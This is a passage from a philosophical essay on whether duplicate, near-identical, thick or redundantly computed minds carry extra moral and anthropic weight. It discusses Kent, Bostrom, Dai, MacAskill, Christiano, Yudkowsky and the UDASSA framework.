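One can also accept Duplication and still give the second experience a low weight. The physicist Kent explores this with a thought experiment about Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old. Technicians can scan her brain and continue her life on an isolated computer, in a simulated world that she finds rich and sociable. They can run this life N times, or they can scan N different patients and run one equally good life for each. The runs don't affect each other, and nobody outside observes them. If the two plans are equally valuable, the technicians should run Alice's life N times, because scanning one brain costs less than scanning N.

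Kent distinguishes two ways to resist this conclusion. *Replication futility* is the view that running Alice's life N times is no better than running it once. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that N runs of her life are worth less than N different lives. Someone can hold either view and still believe that every run is a separate life with its own experiences.

Kent finds replication inferiority intuitively appealing. He says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, he would be hardly more grateful to learn that the same year would run many times. *Population ethics and the value of variety* reports a similar intuition that a hundred identical copies of our universe seem hardly more valuable than one, while a hundred different but equally good universes seem much more appealing.

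The intuition is harder to justify. We value an eleventh orange less than the first because we are tired of oranges, but no run of Alice remembers any other, so she can't get tired of her life. Kent also considers fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. That complaint would apply equally if she received N completely different lives, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with repetition.

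Derek Parfit discussed a related case in which a machine destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. He thought this should seem about as good to the person as ordinary survival, even though the replicas would together live twice as many years. Kent reads this as Parfit leaning towards replication futility, but it is slight evidence, because Parfit's replicas go on to live different lives and he was asking what the original person should want for herself.

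A commenter on Dai's post tests the intuition on an AI at a cinema. For 10 units of value in cash, the AI can see a film worth 100 units to it. For 1,000 units, the owner will make ten thousand copies of the AI, show them all the film and then merge them. If each copy counts fully, their enjoyment is worth a million units and the second offer is a bargain. If repetition adds nothing, the AI would be paying 1,000 units for something worth 100. The commenter thinks a sane AI would decline. The merging makes repetition look especially pointless, because the other 9,999 viewings leave no one with anything more afterwards.

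People might also come to value copies less for reasons unrelated to repetition. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) suggests that if AIs are easy to create and restore from backups, an individual AI's life will be worth much less than a human life is today. This argument is about abundance, so it would apply even if the AIs were all different.

Bostrom's main example is a brain in pain, and Dai's tiled universe is full of pleasure. Many people will agree with both of them, and an agent could do so by counting every repeated pain and ignoring repeated pleasures. That agent would try hard to stop some worthwhile lives from running again. For example, if a life contains pleasures worth 12 and pains worth −10, one run is worth 2, but the agent would value a hundred runs at 12 − 1,000, or −988.

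### Twins in distant galaxies

Under Unification, whether your brain adds any experience to the world depends on brains you will never encounter. Bostrom imagines that at 10:32 tonight your brain enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and begins adding experience. At 10:34 it returns to states that have already occurred elsewhere, and stops adding any. You could not say whether pricking your finger would create any pain until you knew about all those other brains.

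The problem becomes much worse in an infinite universe. Random physical processes have some chance of forming a brain in any possible state, so with infinitely many places for this to happen, every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Nobody could then change which experiences exist. An agent who counted each experience once would have no reason to relieve anyone's pain, since that exact pain would still exist elsewhere. She would have to count copies in order to prefer that pain be rarer.

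The objection affects square-root and flat discounts differently. Under the square-root rule, one more instance adds about 0.0005 if a million others already exist, and this amount shrinks towards zero as the number of instances grows. Under a flat discount, one more instance always adds w. If everyone has a distant twin, the agent multiplies everything she can affect by the same w, so her choices between different people's interests don't change. But she loses Dai's preference for keeping one machine, for the same reason that fifty safe copies elsewhere removed it.

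Dai limits his intuition to copies that are relatively near each other. He says it does not fully extend to copies in other branches of a quantum universe, and even less to copies in other possible worlds, but he has no theory of why. A distance limit would prevent the existence of remote copies from making what happens to local ones unimportant. It would also make a copy's value depend on how far someone had moved it, and Dai's own machines are spread across the universe.

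Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible experience, some observers get a reading of 3.1 because of faults or hallucinations, even if the true temperature is 2.7. Those observers would be very rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that it is correct. But under Unification, each specific experience exists exactly once. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so neither kind is rarer, and the reading is no longer evidence for anything.

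An updateless agent still has this problem, even though she doesn't use self-locating probabilities. In Paul Christiano's calculator example, she bets at 99% if she gives every copy full weight, because 99 times as many copies see "true" when the statement is true as when it is false. If she counts all copies in the same state as one, those who see "true" have a total weight of 1 whether or not the statement is true, so she bets at 50%, as she would without the calculator. Under the square-root rule, the odds are √99 to 1 and she bets at about 91%. With a flat discount and enough copies, she bets at almost 99%.

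This is a stronger objection to steep discounts than the oddness of letting decisions depend on distant galaxies. In a large enough universe, an agent who discounts repetition because enjoying the same thing twice seems pointless will also give too little weight to good evidence.

### Copies and the many-worlds interpretation

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that ignoring copies also conflicts with a leading interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under the many-worlds interpretation, when an experimenter measures a particle that could give either of two results, both results occur. The world's quantum state then has two branches, with a version of her in each. Each branch has a number called an amplitude, and the *Born rule* gives the probability of a result as the square of the size of its amplitude. Amplitudes of √(2/3) and √(1/3), for example, give probabilities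 of 2/3 and 1/3. Experiments confirm the rule very accurately. Defenders of many worlds have to explain the rule, since there is one experimenter on each branch and nothing in the theory is random.

The philosopher of physics Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll consider the experimenter just after the measurement, before she has seen the result. Both versions of her are in the same conscious state, and each can wonder which branch she is on. Sebens and Carroll argue that the Born rule gives the right credences for this question. If the two versions share one experience, there is no fact for her to be uncertain about. Someone who accepts that there are two experiences and only discounts the value of repetition can still accept Sebens and Carroll's argument.

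David Deutsch, another physicist, argues from rational choice, and the post transfers his reasoning to twelve ordinary computers that share a conscious state. Let V(a, b) be the value to that conscious mind of a game in which six computers get a reward a and the other six get b. Deutsch's principles require that adding k to both rewards adds k to the value, that reversing the sign of both rewards reverses the sign of the value, and that swapping the groups changes nothing. Setting k to −a − b gives

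V(a, b) − a − b = V(−b, −a) = −V(a, b),

so V(a, b) is (a + b)/2. Further steps extend this averaging to three groups of four.

Suppose that eight computers get a and four get b. Add a side game that gives an extra y to half of the eight and takes y from the other half. There are now three groups of four, and the value is the average of a + y, a − y and b, which is (2a + b)/3. The side game is worth nothing on balance to those who play it, so the original game must have the same value. If a is 1 and b is 0, rewarding eight computers is worth 2/3, whereas rewarding six is worth 1/2. Someone who ignores copies values rewarding eight and rewarding six equally, so she has to reject a step, most naturally the claim that the side game is neutral, because it turns one shared experience into two different ones. She would then have trouble accepting the corresponding step in Deutsch's quantum argument.

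How serious the conflict is depends on how good these derivations are. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (Mallah, 2008) argues that no attempt to derive the Born rule from many worlds has succeeded, including the approach Deutsch founded. The post does not claim to have found a contradiction, and it leaves open that a future derivation might work by counting distinct conscious states, although there is no obvious reason for that count to match the squared amplitudes.

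A commenter on the post raised a more direct difficulty. If many worlds is true, filling a computer's memory with random data from a quantum source and running it as a program means that every program that fits on the computer runs on some branch. Bostrom's worry about an infinite universe then arises even if space is finite. The post's author had thought otherwise but agreed, and now hopes that many worlds and the view that exact copies don't count again are not both true.

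### Copies that are almost identical

Under Unification, a copy that differs from the original in any felt detail has an experience of its own. MacAskill points out in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that if we combine this with adding up welfare, an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy in which some background object is a slightly different shade adds its full value. The best possible future would then contain an enormous number of lives that differ only in trivial ways. Kent expects the same result from an AI that has learned only that identical lives have no independent value.

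Kent concludes that the value of a set of lives should change smoothly as the lives change. If a single pixel of Alice's visual field briefly changes colour in one run, that run can't be worth much more than it would have been without the glitch. *Counting once* therefore has to cover near-copies too. The blog post *Unique Entity Ethics Solves the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021) defends such a rule by comparing a slightly altered copy to someone who takes a drug that will erase her memory of the day. Few people would regard this as death, although it ends a version of her with an extra day of memories. The post suggests that two minds this similar might count as 1.001 people, or perhaps 1.5. But people may be calm about the drug because the person who takes it survives, whatever they think near-copies are worth.

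A smooth discount needs a measure of how different two lives are, and nobody has one. A reader of Dai's post compared three approaches. Counting a copy with any difference as a whole new person brings back the jump. Counting only the information needed to describe a copy, given a description of the original, avoids the jump but makes eccentric people worth more than conventional ones. The reader preferred the third approach, which counts the difference up to a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1, a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 adds a tenth of a person, while people at distances of 5 and 50 both count in full. Critics called the ceiling arbitrary. Its defender replied that it matches how people already treat one another, and that giving humans unequal moral status would be dangerous.

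Kent shares this fear. He suggests treating the distance between any two people now alive as infinite for all practical purposes, and warns that other measures could become coded attempts to dehumanise some group. He doubts that this is enough to deal with worker ants or sheep. It may not be enough for a vast future population either. If the space of possible lives is *compact*, which roughly means that a finite number of regions can cover it however small the regions are, then for any distance you choose, a large enough population must contain two lives closer together than that.

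The most developed proposal is MacAskill's own, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In this theory, types of experience form a landscape, with similar types close together. Each experience contributes welfare to its own location and to nearby ones, and each further contribution to the same location adds less value.

A toy version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for experiences that are only very slightly good or bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare evenly over that cell and its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A cell that receives an amount x adds x/(x + 1) to the value of the world, which is always less than 1. An experience in the middle of one side spreads over six cells. If its welfare is 6, each cell receives 1, and the experience is worth 6 × 1/2, or 3.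 With three copies, each cell receives 3, and together they are worth 6 × 3/4, or 4.5. The value of the copies stays below 6 however many there are, while a varied population can approach 9.

The full theory has vastly more types, and MacAskill wants the discount to be slight until the number of similar experiences is very large. He thinks two blissful clones are almost twice as good as one. This view supports Dai's low opinion of a universe filled with one mind but gives little support to his choice about the machines, because a hundred copies would probably be worth nearly a hundred times as much as one.

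The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from identical, maximally happy lives to more varied ones makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill accepts this and replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept something similar. He also asks whether you would spend a very long life repeating your best moment, even if you could never get bored. *The reified referent* replies that variety may be useful without being valuable in itself.

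Discounting lives for similarity is hardest to defend when the lives are bad. A commenter on the 2021 blog post imagines a million people in a dystopia, each with one small joy that nobody else has. Suppose each life is worth −9 with the joy and −10 without it. If the joys make the lives distinct enough to count in full, the total is −9 million. Without the joys, the lives are nearly identical. If they then count as roughly one life, the total is about −10, so an agent who used this rule would take the joys away.

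Forethought calls a related problem "cheap suffering". On MacAskill's view, if enough suffering of one kind already exists, adding vastly more makes the world almost no worse, and one barely worthwhile life could outweigh the addition. He could apply the discount only to good experiences, but then there would be no limit to how bad a world could be, and a tiny chance of extreme suffering could outweigh everything else. He thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats suffering.

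This theory, too, makes the value of a new life depend on similar lives elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt or on other planets. MacAskill thinks this is tolerable, because each life would affect only a tiny part of the landscape and ordinary populations would rarely overlap. But if the universe is infinite, as he concedes it may well be, every part of the landscape may already be full. He prefers to fix this with hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Saving a life would then still make the world better, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

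## Is a thicker or redundant computer more than one mind?

An agent who gives every copy full weight still has to decide how much hardware counts as one copy. This is easy for Dai's hundred distant machines, but harder for two machines that touch, or for one machine with redundant parts.

### Cutting a computer in half

Paul Christiano illustrated the difficulty in 2011 with a computer two atoms thick that runs a mind. Someone cuts it into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the same mind.

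Suppose an hour on a machine one atom thick is worth 10, and that separate machines each count in full. After the thick machine is cut into two such layers, the hour is worth 20 in total. If the thick machine had a weight of 1, the hour was worth only 10 before, so the cut added 10 without changing anything either layer was computing. If the hour was already worth 20, the thick machine had a weight of 2, and one run of a program can count for more than another because its computer contains more matter.

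Christiano would rather give a thick computer double weight than say that cutting it into two layers adds value, because he can't find a good point for the value to change. Each layer might be able to run without the other while they are still touching. Two separate machines might compare their states at regular intervals and destroy themselves if the states differ, and it would be strange if this check removed one of the minds. The double weight follows from his rule that an experience counts for more if it has more short descriptions, since each layer supplies one. He admits that comparing different kinds of hardware seems to require arbitrary choices.

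A reader tested the double weight with a thought experiment. You learn that you live in a simulation on a two-atom computer, and its keeper will either move you to a one-atom computer or toss a coin and shut you down if it lands heads. Moving leaves you with a weight of 1, and the coin toss gives you a half chance of keeping a weight of 2, so the expected weight is the same. Under the double weight, you should therefore be indifferent between the two, but the reader doubted that anyone would be.

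Another reader imagined a computer two atoms thick that loses a layer if a coin lands heads. If thickness counts, the mind has a weight of 1 after heads and 2 after tails. An agent who weights winnings this way would pay up to £2/3 for a coupon worth £1 on tails, by the formula for Sleeping Beauty's coupon. Beauty pays that much because she wakes twice on tails, but this computer has one continuous run however the coin lands. The reader thought that losing a layer should make little difference.

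Nothing in a program indicates how thick its computer is, how many copies of the program exist, or whether it is being run at all. Some people conclude from the first fact that thickness cannot matter, but the same reasoning would imply that running a mind once is no different from never running it.

### Where the second mind comes from

Bostrom divides a computer more slowly, to find the stage at which a second experience appears. He starts with a copper wire and imagines a plane along its length that no current happens to cross. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane. Finally, he moves the two halves far apart and adjusts the power supply so that each has the original current and voltage. Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two computers.

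Imagining a plane between the halves changes nothing, and moving them apart doesn't affect how they work once they are insulated from each other. If there are two experiences at the end, the second must have appeared when the insulation was added. Yet the insulation doesn't change what actually happens in the wire, only what would have happened if, for example, something had blocked the upper half. Before the insulation was added, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this and would allow each half to process its own inputs. Bostrom concludes that such counterfactual connections help determine how many minds there are.

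He therefore accepts that a sheet of insulation can add a mind, which is close to what Christiano rejects. But he also argues that the second mind can come into existence gradually.

Suppose an engineer adds the insulation one component at a time. She starts by doubling single gates and merging their outputs. This adds no second stream of experience, because a single gate is far too simple to produce any. She then lengthens the separate stretches of circuit until they cover a large part of the machine for a significant time. Once a stretch is extensive enough to produce an experience on its own, doubling it produces a second copy of that experience. If the whole machine ran as two separate computers for one minute in every hour, and a minute were long enough to produce an experience, an hour of running would produce 61 minutes of experience.

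### Fractions of a mind

The engineer could instead put leaky insulation everywhere at once. Bostrom models a leak as a random device that lets a signal through with probability p, so the halves are completely separate when p is 0 and effectively uninsulated when p is 1. Suppose p is high and the devices reset constantly, but by an enormous coincidence none of them lets a signal through during the whole run. The halves then behave exactly as if they were separate.

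Someone might argue that there are two experiences because nothing crossed between the computer's two halves. But a system may need to be reliable to count as carrying out a computation at all. Reliability comes in degrees, so the doubling of experience would too, and there might be something like 1.78 experiences.

The same puzzle arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Bostrom first considers a working gate fitted with a device that disables it at random times and picks a random output. If the devices disable no gates during a run, the program has run properly. If they disable some gates and the random outputs happen to be correct, the machine has only mimicked the program.

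He then considers a gate that has no sound core. Its only disposition is to give the correct output with a probability of 0.99. In a computer built from such gates, every gate could happen to respond correctly throughout a run. Similar lucky runs are possible on less and less reliable machines, ending with one whose outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. The first machines in the series run the program, and the last produces only noise that happens to match it. It would be arbitrary to pick one level of reliability at which all the experience disappears. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, because the drop in reliability affects every part of it equally.

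Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls gradually, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The fraction measures only quantity, so pain on that machine would feel exactly the same as on a perfect one.

Another possibility is that the question has no definite answer, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Bostrom replies that fractions could then serve as a more precise version of the ordinary concept of a mind. This seems right for an agent that has to multiply value by a weight, because it needs a number. Any rule that avoids a sudden jump will have to use fractions somewhere. But the argument does not determine how quickly the weight should fall, so a machine whose gates are 99% reliable could have a weight of 0.98 or 0.5.

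### Three processors that vote

Some flight computers use three processors for safety. All three compute each step from the same inputs, a voting circuit picks the majority's answer, and all three continue from that answer. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) asks whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times the weight of someone who runs on one.

Suppose each processor has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and a step produces a single 0 or 1. The voting circuit is perfect and adds no significant mass. The table gives the weight of a mind during a run with no errors.

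| What sets the weight | One processor | Three that vote | Three with no voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter or energy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Causally independent runs | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Distinct programs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability, added up over independent runs | 0.98 | 0.9994 | 2.94 |

Bostrom gives no formula for reliability, so the last row uses a simple one, 2r − 1, where r is the chance of getting a step right. This formula gives a perfect machine a weight of 1 and a machine that outputs coin tosses a weight of 0. With voting, the machine gets a step right unless at least two processors fail, so r rises to about 0.9997.

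Another rule weights a mind by the matter or energy in the computer that runs it. Under this rule, cutting Christiano's computer in two doesn't change the total weight, because the amount of matter stays the same. *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (yass, 2021) leans towards this rule, with some doubts, after considering two selfish brains. One has twice the mass of the other, and the lighter one consists of three synchronised copies wired to a single body. You are one of the two brains but don't know which. Weighting by mass gives a probability of 2/3 that you are the heavy one, counting physical copies gives 1/4, and treating the two as equal patterns gives 1/2. yass thinks the same weights should determine how much other people care about each brain, so under the mass rule a pain in the heavy brain matters twice as much as the same pain in the light one.

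If a new chip runs the same mind on a tenth of the energy, weighting by energy makes each of that mind's pains count a tenth as much, even though they feel the same. Weighting by mass also counts parts that compute nothing, such as the casing. One of yass's readers suggested counting only the energy used for computation. But the particles in a working circuit constantly push on one another to hold it together, and yass asked why that motion should not count as well.

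Bostrom's account of the insulated wire supports counting causally independent runs. When three processors vote at every step, they don't act independently for long enough to have separate experiences, so there is one mind. But in a run without errors, the voting circuit never overrules a processor. If an engineer removes the circuit beforehand, each processor goes through the same states it would have gone through anyway, yet the weight rises from 1 to 3. If the mind is in pain, removing the circuit triples the harm under this rule. The engineer could get the same result by leaving the circuit in place and having the processors vote once an hour.

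Another of yass's readers questioned whether nature could count minds this way. The reader argued that we say a pocket calculator could have received different inputs because we are uncertain about what it will receive, and an omniscient observer would have no such uncertainty. An account by the philosopher Colin Klein, which Bostrom cites, suggests an answer. It relies on what a system's parts are disposed to do, and copper's disposition to conduct electricity seems as real as its mass. Even so, it is odd for a disposition that plays no part in a run to determine how much pain the run contains.

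An agent who counts distinct programs can ignore the cut, the insulation and the voting circuit. She still faces the earlier objections to counting an experience only once, and redundant hardware raises a new one. If an engineer suspends the voting for a minute and shows each of the three processors a slightly different scene, there are three different experiences, with a total weight of 3. Once the processors have forgotten the differences and their states match again, the engineer turns the voting back on, and the weight returns to 1. Someone could use the same procedure with a trillion processors to make a pleasant minute count a trillion times.

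In the error-free run, the single processor goes through the same states as a perfect one, yet its weight is 0.98 because of errors that could have happened but did not. A torturer could make the victim's pain count for less by using less reliable parts, and the victim would not notice. Gates that are right only 60% of the time would reduce the weight to 0.2, but such a machine would hardly ever finish a program. The chance of just a hundred gates all responding correctly is less than 1 in 10²². The rule therefore barely changes the weight of ordinary computers, and its strangest results occur in runs that almost never happen.

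### Splitting brains and winning lotteries

Yudkowsky had already written about thickness in *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008), a story about aliens called Ebborians. Their brains resemble thick sheets of paper, and they reproduce by splitting down the thickness while fully conscious. For many picoseconds during the split, the electrical charges in each half still affect those in the other. One Ebborian asks exactly when one person becomes two. A sceptic answers that neither an experiment nor the Ebborians' own experience could ever reveal the moment.

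A third Ebborian replies that the timing of the split could affect what someone should expect. Suppose surgeons anaesthetise you, toss a coin, and split your brain only if it lands heads. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem with heads and tails swapped, so the probability of heads is 2/3 if you count future selves equally and 1/2 if you ignore their number. The probability you assign could therefore depend on whether the split is complete when you wake.

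The same character then imagines a brain thick enough to split into a million layers. Suppose half the layers become 500,000 thin brains that wake in green rooms, and the other half form three thick brains that wake in red rooms. If you count brains, you should be almost certain of seeing green. Surgeons then join the green brains into one brain and the red brains into another of equal thickness. The temporary split seems to have made you almost certain to end up as the brain from the green rooms. If weight depends on thickness instead, each colour has half the weight throughout, so the operation doesn't change which brain you should expect to be.

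Yudkowsky later said he was drifting towards the view that a computer with twice as much material contains twice as much person, though he was not yet convinced. One reason was that he could find no exact point at which a splitting computer becomes two causal processes. This is a better argument for counting matter than any intuition about heavy brains.

*The Anthropic Trilemma* adapts the trick to computers, where weighting by matter no longer prevents it. A person running as a program buys a ticket in a quantum lottery in which every ticket wins on some branch. Her chance of winning is one in a billion. If she wins, her computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and merges them back into one. If she loses, she wakes up as usual. The computer merges two copies by comparing them bit by bit and keeping one if they match.

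During those ten seconds, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹², or 1,000, against about 1 for losing, so she should apparently be 99.9% sure of waking up to find that she has won. After the merger she cannot tell how many processors she is running on, so she should notice only that she has won. The trillion copies need a trillion times as much hardware, so weighting them by matter gives the same result as counting them.

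Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept that anyone can choose her future this way. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that she should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won after fifteen, so these expectations do not combine as probabilities should. One could also deny that it makes sense to expect to be any particular person later, but Yudkowsky finds that hard to believe. Denying that copies add weight may not help either, because each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging.

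Quantum branching avoids the problem because new branches share the weight of the branch they split from, and merging them restores the original total. Yudkowsky does not see how to set up similar rules for computers, since people can add processors, remove them or move them from one mind to another.

A commenter on his post pointed out that the dilemma would not arise for an updateless agent, who doesn't decide by asking what she will experience next. If she gives every copy full weight, the plan is worth a thousand times as much as one person's ten seconds of joy, and she can compare that with the cost of the computing. The plan doesn't improve her one-in-a-billion chance of being rich afterwards.

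The commenter also warned that human preferences depend heavily on anticipation, and that there is no obvious way to translate them into an updateless agent's values. Suppose you are going to be tortured in an hour, and could first make 99 copies of yourself who won't be tortured. If the torture is worth −100 and an ordinary hour is worth 0, an agent who adds up value over the copies gets −100 whether or not she makes the copies. An agent who averages over them gets −1 if she makes them, so she would make as many as she could.

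## Can description length set the weights?

Christiano's double weight for a two-atom computer follows from a more general rule called UDASSA, in which the weight of an experience depends on the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. An agent who adopted UDASSA would not need separate policies for copies, thick hardware and infinite universes, because program length would set the weights in all three cases.

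### Random programs

The name combines the *universal distribution* with the *absolute self-selection assumption*. The universal distribution is defined using a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Suppose the machine reads a tape of random bits, each set by a fair coin toss. It stops reading when it has a complete program, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, because each of the first L tosses must match the program. The weight of an output is the chance that the machine produces it, which is the sum of 2^−L over all programs that produce that output.

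An output with a single 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and so does an output with two 11-bit programs. The weight is roughly 2 to the power of minus the *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the early discussions, applies the distribution to experience in *Summary of UDASSA*. He divides a conscious life into *observer-moments*, each too brief for any perceptible change. A detailed enough record of a brain during such a moment is a string of bits, which a universal computer could print. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. UDASSA makes the chance of drawing each one proportional to its weight under the universal distribution. An updateless agent does not need the draw, but she could use the same numbers as instance weights.

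Finney admits that tables and the number 3 also have descriptions, and that the number 3 has a far shorter one than any person. This is a difficulty for a theory that uses description length to predict which thing you are likely to be. An agent adding up value can ignore the number 3, because nothing good or bad happens to it.

### A world and a pointer

A program that simply contained the record of a brain would be at least gigabytes long. Finney suspects that much shorter programs exist, and that they have two parts. One part generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other, the pointer, picks out a moment of experience within it. If the parts have n and m bits, the program contributes a weight of 2^−(n+m). Finney estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized region of the visible universe, and that the whole pointer might need fewer than 1,000. (He left out the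 branches of a many-worlds universe.)

The length of the pointer matters because some very simple programs eventually produce every possible record. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on will at some point print a number that matches the record of your brain. If your experience got that program's full weight, you would have to conclude that you were probably a number in a list. But a pointer to that number has to contain it, so the pointer is as long as the record itself. The same reasoning applies to a crystal in which some selection of vibrating atoms happens to match the pattern of a brain, because the pointer would have to specify the selection.

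Nobody has proved that the shortest programs divide neatly into one part that generates the world and another that finds a place in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a program might use the same bits for both. Many of UDASSA's supporters rely on the two-part picture, but Christiano has told Carlsmith that he does not endorse it in any straightforward sense.

### The mailing list

Wei Dai started the "everything" mailing list in January 1998 for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), he listed several ways to spread probability over observers. One of them weights each observer's experience directly by the universal distribution, and this became UDASSA.

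Another option was to give every observer in a world the full weight of that world, which favours populous worlds, as SIA does. Dai dismissed it immediately because simple counting programs that contain enormous numbers of observers would get nearly all the weight. He also considered dividing each world's weight equally among its observers, which avoids favouring populous worlds, as SSA does when the reference class includes everyone. Neither rule works if a world has infinitely many observers.

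In *Re: Doomsday Example* (1998), Finney suggested using the universal distribution for the prior probabilities in the Doomsday argument. He set out the combined theory, UDASSA, in *UD + ASSA* (2005). Christiano reached the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (April 2011), apparently without knowing of the earlier work, and then added a note crediting Dai. In the wiki page *UDASSA*, which traces this history, Issa Rice also thinks Christiano rediscovered the idea independently. Later that month, Christiano wrote that UDASSA was the only framework for anthropic reasoning he knew of that he would be comfortable using for a real decision. By then Dai had abandoned it for updateless decision theory.

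### Four copies in a billion places

Suppose that K bits specify the laws and starting state of a world, and that the world has 2^30 locations, or about a billion, each with a 30-bit address. A program that picks out the experience at one location has K + 30 bits, so it contributes a weight of 2^−(K+30). If the same experience occurs at four locations, four such programs specify it, and its total weight is

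4 × 2^−(K+30) = 2^−(K+28).

Copies therefore add weight in proportion to their number, so the two options in Dai's story of the hundred machines are equally good. Christiano accepts this, and wrote in a reply to Dai that two copies with probability 1/2 are no different from one copy with probability 1.

The size of the world matters too. If another world has an equally short program but 2^31 locations, each address needs 31 bits and the four copies have a total weight of 2^−(K+29). Eight copies would bring the total back to 2^−(K+28). With addresses like these, the weight depends on the share of locations at which the experience occurs. The presumptuous philosopher's larger universe therefore gets no extra weight if it contains a trillion trillion times as many observers only because it is a trillion trillion times as big.

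The locations in an infinite world can't all have equal weight, but their addresses can have different lengths. One simple scheme gives the locations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. In other schemes the weights fall off much more slowly, but their total can't exceed 1 either, because each weight is the chance that the tape begins in a particular way. An experience that occurs infinitely often therefore has a finite total weight, which an agent can compare with the weights of other experiences. Christiano imagines an experience at a step of the universe's history whose number has 56 digits. That number alone takes about 185 bits to write down. Supporters hope that long addresses will also keep down the weight of Boltzmann brains.

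### Thick brains and moving targets

If each layer of atoms in a computer has its own address, a mind running on a machine eight layers thick has eight times the weight it would have on one layer. Finney also concluded that large, slow brains outweigh small, fast ones, because they take up more space and time and so are easier to locate. Suppose someone uploads her mind to a computer that has a thousandth of her brain's volume and runs a thousand times as fast. Locating one of her moments takes about 10 more bits in space and 10 more in time, so each moment has about a millionth of its former weight. She has a thousand times as many moments in a year, so the year has about a thousandth of its former weight. Finney compared such an upload to taking a large chance of dying, and tentatively accepted the result.

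These calculations treat a pointer as a plain address, but a pointer can also be a program that finds something and then follows it. The reader who imagined a two-atom-thick computer losing a layer on heads used this to question Christiano's double weight. A program can locate the computer while it still has both layers and track it from then on. Losing a layer hardly changes the program's length, so it hardly changes the weight. If the computer instead splits into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to choose which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight.

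Copying a person also divides her weight among the copies if the description tracks her over time, whereas with plain addresses the copies add weight. Suppose a 30-bit address locates her, and a machine later turns her into four copies. Specifying which copy to follow takes 2 more bits, so each copy gets a weight of 2^−(K+32), ignoring the length of the tracking instructions. The four together get 2^−(K+30), the same weight she had before.

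Rice finds the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. If programs of equal length pick out all three possible wakings, tails gets two-thirds of the weight, and Beauty will pay up to £2/3 for Armstrong's coupon. But a program might use one bit for the coin and a second bit for the day only if the coin landed tails. The heads waking then gets a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4, so she will pay no more than £1/2. Rice isn't sure which is right.

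### Landmarks and keys

A pointer can also locate a copy by its route from a landmark. Suppose one of the four copies in the billion-location world lives near the largest black hole. If it takes 12 bits to describe how to find the black hole and 5 more to give the route from there, that copy has a 17-bit pointer. Its weight is about 2^−(K+17), roughly 2,000 times the combined weight of all four copies with plain addresses. The other three copies now add less than 0.04% to the total, so destroying the copy near the black hole would remove almost all of the weight.

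Readers asked Christiano whether being near a landmark would matter this much. He agreed that UDASSA has many such consequences, but he didn't expect black holes to be important, because a program would have to define "supermassive black hole". If the definition took 100 bits, the plain 30-bit address would still be shorter. A landmark that was very easy to describe would make a difference.

Rice applies UDASSA to a puzzle about encryption that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. With modern cryptography, a computer can run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the machine seems to be shuffling random strings. On Rice's reading of UDASSA, the machine still produces your experience, but with a lower weight,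 because the pointer has to locate the key as well as the machine. If each takes 30 bits, the experience has a weight of 2^−(K+60), about a billionth of what it would have without encryption. Destroying the key wouldn't reduce the weight to zero, since a program could still find the key at an earlier point in the world's history.

### Why Dai gave up his theory

Dai explained his change of mind in two messages in 2007, and later reposted them in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. One describes a mad scientist who has uploaded you and imprisoned you in a simulation. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, and will support your family if you correctly guess whether it landed on 0. If it landed on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer, and all 91 of you will give the same answer. One of the ten equally likely worlds contains 91 of you and the other nine contain one each, so under the self-selection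 assumption you would be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it did not, because that answer gets his family supported in nine worlds out of ten.

One reader replied that 91% could be the right degree of confidence, since the family gets paid once per world, however many copies there are. Another doubted the figure, because picking out one of the duplicates takes extra bits. Neither reply gives an agent a reason to guess 0. The duplicates' weights don't affect the choice, because the payment goes to the family. Description length could still set the family's weight, so the story counts against the self-selection assumption but not against the universal distribution.

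Dai has also pointed out that UDASSA does not help with expectations about the future, because it assigns a weight to each moment but does not connect one moment to the next. For example, if someone copies you and then copies the copy, UDASSA does not determine whether you should have expected to end up as the original with a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

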